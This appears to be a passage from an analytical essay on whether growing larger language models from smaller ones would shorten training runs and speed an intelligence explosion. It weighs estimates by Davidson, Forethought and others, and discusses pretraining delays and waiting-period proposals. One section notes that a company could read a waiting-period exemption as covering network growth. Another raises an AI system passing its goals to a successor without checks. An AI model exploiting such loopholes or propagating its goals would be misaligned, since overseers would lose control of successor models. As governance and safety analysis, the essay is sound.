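The best-known result for layer stacking, a 54.6% speedup, would cut a 100-day training run to 65 days. This is about 0.63 of a doubling in training efficiency (log₂ 1.546). Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months, at which rate the speedup would equal a little over five months of progress. In Davidson's simulation, efficiency initially doubles about once a month, so the same speedup would equal about 19 days of progress.

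If a laboratory can use growth only once, one model is finished up to 35 days sooner and later runs take as long as before. If growth shortens every run by the same percentage, it saves fewer days as the runs get shorter. With runs of 100, 50 and 25 days, growth saves 35, 18 and 9 days. If run lengths kept halving, the runs would take 200 days in total, and growth would save about 71 days.

Even if growth produces a saving in every generation, it doesn't reduce the work needed for later doublings of pace. In Davidson's first calculation, adopting growth would reduce the software doublings needed for the first doubling of pace from 6 to 5.37. The second doubling of pace would again take 6, because growth would already be in use and halving the training time again would require a full doubling of efficiency from other sources.

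The number would stay at 5.37 only if the gain compounded. The speedup from growth would have to multiply by 1.55 at each step, reaching 3.7 by the third. None of the experiments shows anything like this. The three expansions by Yano and colleagues each saved the same 25%.

The simulation gives a similar result for a saving that recurs. Interpolating between Davidson's results for initial runs of 30 and 100 days implies that a 65-day run would reduce the time to the endpoint from 16 months to about 13 when N is 3. This calculation represents a permanent improvement because, with a shorter initial run, each later day of training also adds a larger fraction to the existing total. It probably overstates the benefit, because it adds the gain from stacking to a model that already assumes full inheritance.

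These figures depend heavily on which growth result is assumed. Bu's late growth made models of up to 2 billion parameters 3 to 5 times more compute-efficient. The same gain at the frontier would shorten a 100-day training run to between 20 and 33 days, close to Davidson's faster case. But if stacking gives only a fixed head start, it would shorten a 100-day run with as many tokens as LongCat-Flash's by less than a day.

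### New architectures and finished predecessors

Automated researchers would presumably look for better architectures, which may be able to reuse few of the old weights, as with Solar Open 2. A new tokenizer splits text into different tokens, so the old token tables become largely unusable, although the layers between them could still be a useful starting point. If only the training data is new, the old weights still have the right shapes, but they may preserve behavior learned from worse data.

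A laboratory should stop growing new models from old ones when a design that can't reuse the old weights would improve training efficiency by more than growth does. If growth gives a 1.55-fold speedup, this could happen after 19 days at the pace of progress in Davidson's simulation, assuming every improvement were incompatible with the old weights. But many improvements would be compatible, because better optimizers, learning-rate schedules and data filters don't change the shapes of the weight matrices.

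A laboratory might also get around the problem by training a small, disposable source for each generation, like those in the stacking experiments, with whatever architecture, tokenizer and data it had chosen for the next model. Saturation wouldn't be a problem either, because the source would never be overtrained.

But nothing would then pass from one generation to the next. Growth of this kind is an ordinary training technique that human engineers can adopt before AI research is automated. If the leading laboratories already use it, their current training times already reflect the saving, so it can't be counted again.

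Inheriting from a real predecessor takes more planning. Wang, Ding and colleagues recommend growing from a checkpoint saved before the final learning-rate decay, and a laboratory could keep such checkpoints for every model. It could also train one network continuously at a high learning rate, enlarge it periodically, and run a short decay on a copy whenever it needed a usable model. This would be the closest practical counterpart to Davidson's running total. However, a fresh agent overtook OpenAI Five with a fifth of the compute, which suggests that such a network might eventually stop improving.

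Choosing operators, growth factors and learning rates has made growth laborious, and automated researchers could take over this work. Forethought suggests that they could remove bugs before experiments begin, stop each experiment as soon as it has produced the important result, and predict the results of large runs from small ones. If growth settings carry over between network sizes as well as Ma and colleagues found, automated researchers could do most of the tuning on small networks.

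Even with abundant labour, those trials still require compute. In the largest experiment by Ma and colleagues, tuning cancelled more than half of the saving. A laboratory would do better to tune a method once and reuse it for several generations of models than to tune it again for each one.

### Work that growth does not shorten

After pretraining, a successor model also goes through reinforcement learning, instruction tuning and safety tests, and growth experiments seldom measure whether those stages become faster. Suppose pretraining takes 60 days of a 100-day cycle and the later stages take 40. A 35% saving on pretraining then cuts 21 days, which shortens the cycle to 79 days, whereas a 35% saving on the whole cycle would shorten it to 65.

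Research before training may take even longer. Davidson wrote in early 2025 that training took about three months, while leading models came out one to two years apart. Growth would have shortened that interval by about one month, or 4% to 9%, if research and training took place one after the other. In practice they overlap, so the effect on release dates could be smaller.

Final training runs also use less than half of laboratories' research and development compute. Most of that compute goes to producing data and running internal research, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Saving 35% on the final runs would therefore free less than 18% of the total. A laboratory might gain more by using the freed compute for experiments than by finishing the run sooner.

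Data could become the tighter limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems above human level would have to make better training data than any that exists, and that this would slow an explosion but not stop it. Tom Reed, a sceptic whom Transformer interviewed, thinks AI systems would need such data even to master researching new models. A growth operator can carry over what a network learned from its old data, but it doesn't produce better data for the next stage.

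Some improvements need no new pretraining. Davidson's version without retraining represents better prompting, better tool use, more efficient ways of running a model and perhaps fine-tuning. Because these take effect quickly, a real explosion might fall between the 5 and 16 months in the simulation. Growing networks from smaller ones can shorten only the part of the delay that comes from training new networks.

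In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover consider it plausible that further post-training of existing pretrained networks could produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, AI research could become fully automated without another large pretraining run, and growing larger networks from smaller ones would matter mainly for later models.

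### What a six-week delay does

Anthropic recently did the opposite, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

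The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it to have much less effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay of only 2 to 3 days, and adds that the group's model probably underestimates the delay slightly. The estimate depends on research and development continuing while pretraining is on hold.

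Researchers can keep improving algorithms during the delay, so the later run starts with a better method. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. Analyzing a proposed limit on pretraining, they argue that a company could use the overhang to catch up quickly once the limit ended, possibly returning close to its original path.

A six-week delay in starting a training run can shrink to a few days by the finish if algorithms improve quickly. Suppose a run takes 100 days and algorithmic progress doubles training efficiency every 60 days. A run that starts 42 days later begins with algorithms 1.62 times as efficient, so it needs 62 days to match the original model and finishes on day 104, four days after the original. If efficiency doubled every six months instead, the later run would finish on day 127. The example ignores any improvements that the original run could adopt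 partway through.

Existing models can also keep doing research during the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to study a related proposal that companies wait before using each new model for AI research. They point out that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

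Repeated waits delay progress much more than one late run does. In Gould and Bostock's analysis, a 14-day wait for every new model would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would postpone it by 126 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the explosion would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

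These estimates suggest that growth would matter much more if it saved time in every generation rather than only once. If shortening a training run has the opposite effect of an equal delay, saving 35 days once would bring dangerous capabilities forward by only about two days, while saving time in every generation could bring them forward by weeks or months. The comparison is rough because a waiting period stays the same length, while the time saved by growth would shrink as training runs became shorter.

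Growth also complicates the design of waiting periods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits to prevent a fully autonomous cycle of self-improvement. In the passage that Lifland quotes, developers would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to enhance the capabilities of future ones. Starting the next model from the new model's weights during that period would plausibly break the rule, even if the new model did no research.

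A related proposal could have the opposite result. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) would let a company keep training a saved model's weights during the wait, and rejects a ban on training the next version partly because the ban would create an algorithmic overhang. The post doesn't mention growing networks, but a company could argue that the exemption covers enlarging a network and training it further.

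### Growing a successor without understanding its weights

Many people who doubt that an AI system could improve itself point out that nobody can read what most of a network's weights encode. A programmer usually has to understand a program before improving it, and an AI system might seem to need to understand its own weights in the same way.

Growth methods show that a system doesn't need to understand what its own weights do, even to build a successor from them. The proof that Net2Net preserves a network's outputs holds regardless of what each neuron detects. Layer stacking copies whole layers without examining them, and LiGO uses gradient descent to find a map from the smaller network's weights to the larger network's. Further training then determines what the added neurons and layers do.

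Developers have trained many generations of language models from scratch without understanding how the networks work inside. Growth shows that they can also reuse a particular network's weights without this understanding. Slow progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, would therefore not prevent an automated researcher from using growth to build a successor.

The measurements used to choose an operator are also simple. Li and colleagues picked layers to copy by measuring how much each one changed its input, and Karp and colleagues picked operators by their loss after a short trial. A program can calculate both even if no one understands what the layers represent. Better understanding could still make growth more efficient, for example by identifying which parts of an old network would hold back the new one, as some leftover parameters did in OpenAI Five.

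Understanding is much harder to do without when checking what kind of successor has emerged. Even if growth preserves the source's function, later training can change the successor's goals, honesty or response to safety instructions while the loss keeps falling. An AI system trying to pass its goals on to its successor would face this problem, as would a developer trying to preserve safety training.

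The grown language models that Yano and colleagues compared made more similar predictions than separately trained ones. That is some reason to expect continuity, but similar predictions on ordinary text don't establish similar behaviour in rare or dangerous situations. Inheritance can also preserve unwanted traits, as Agarwal and colleagues warned about students trained to imitate a teacher. A laboratory that automated growth would still have to test each successor for such traits, and growth doesn't shorten that part of the successor-training cycle.
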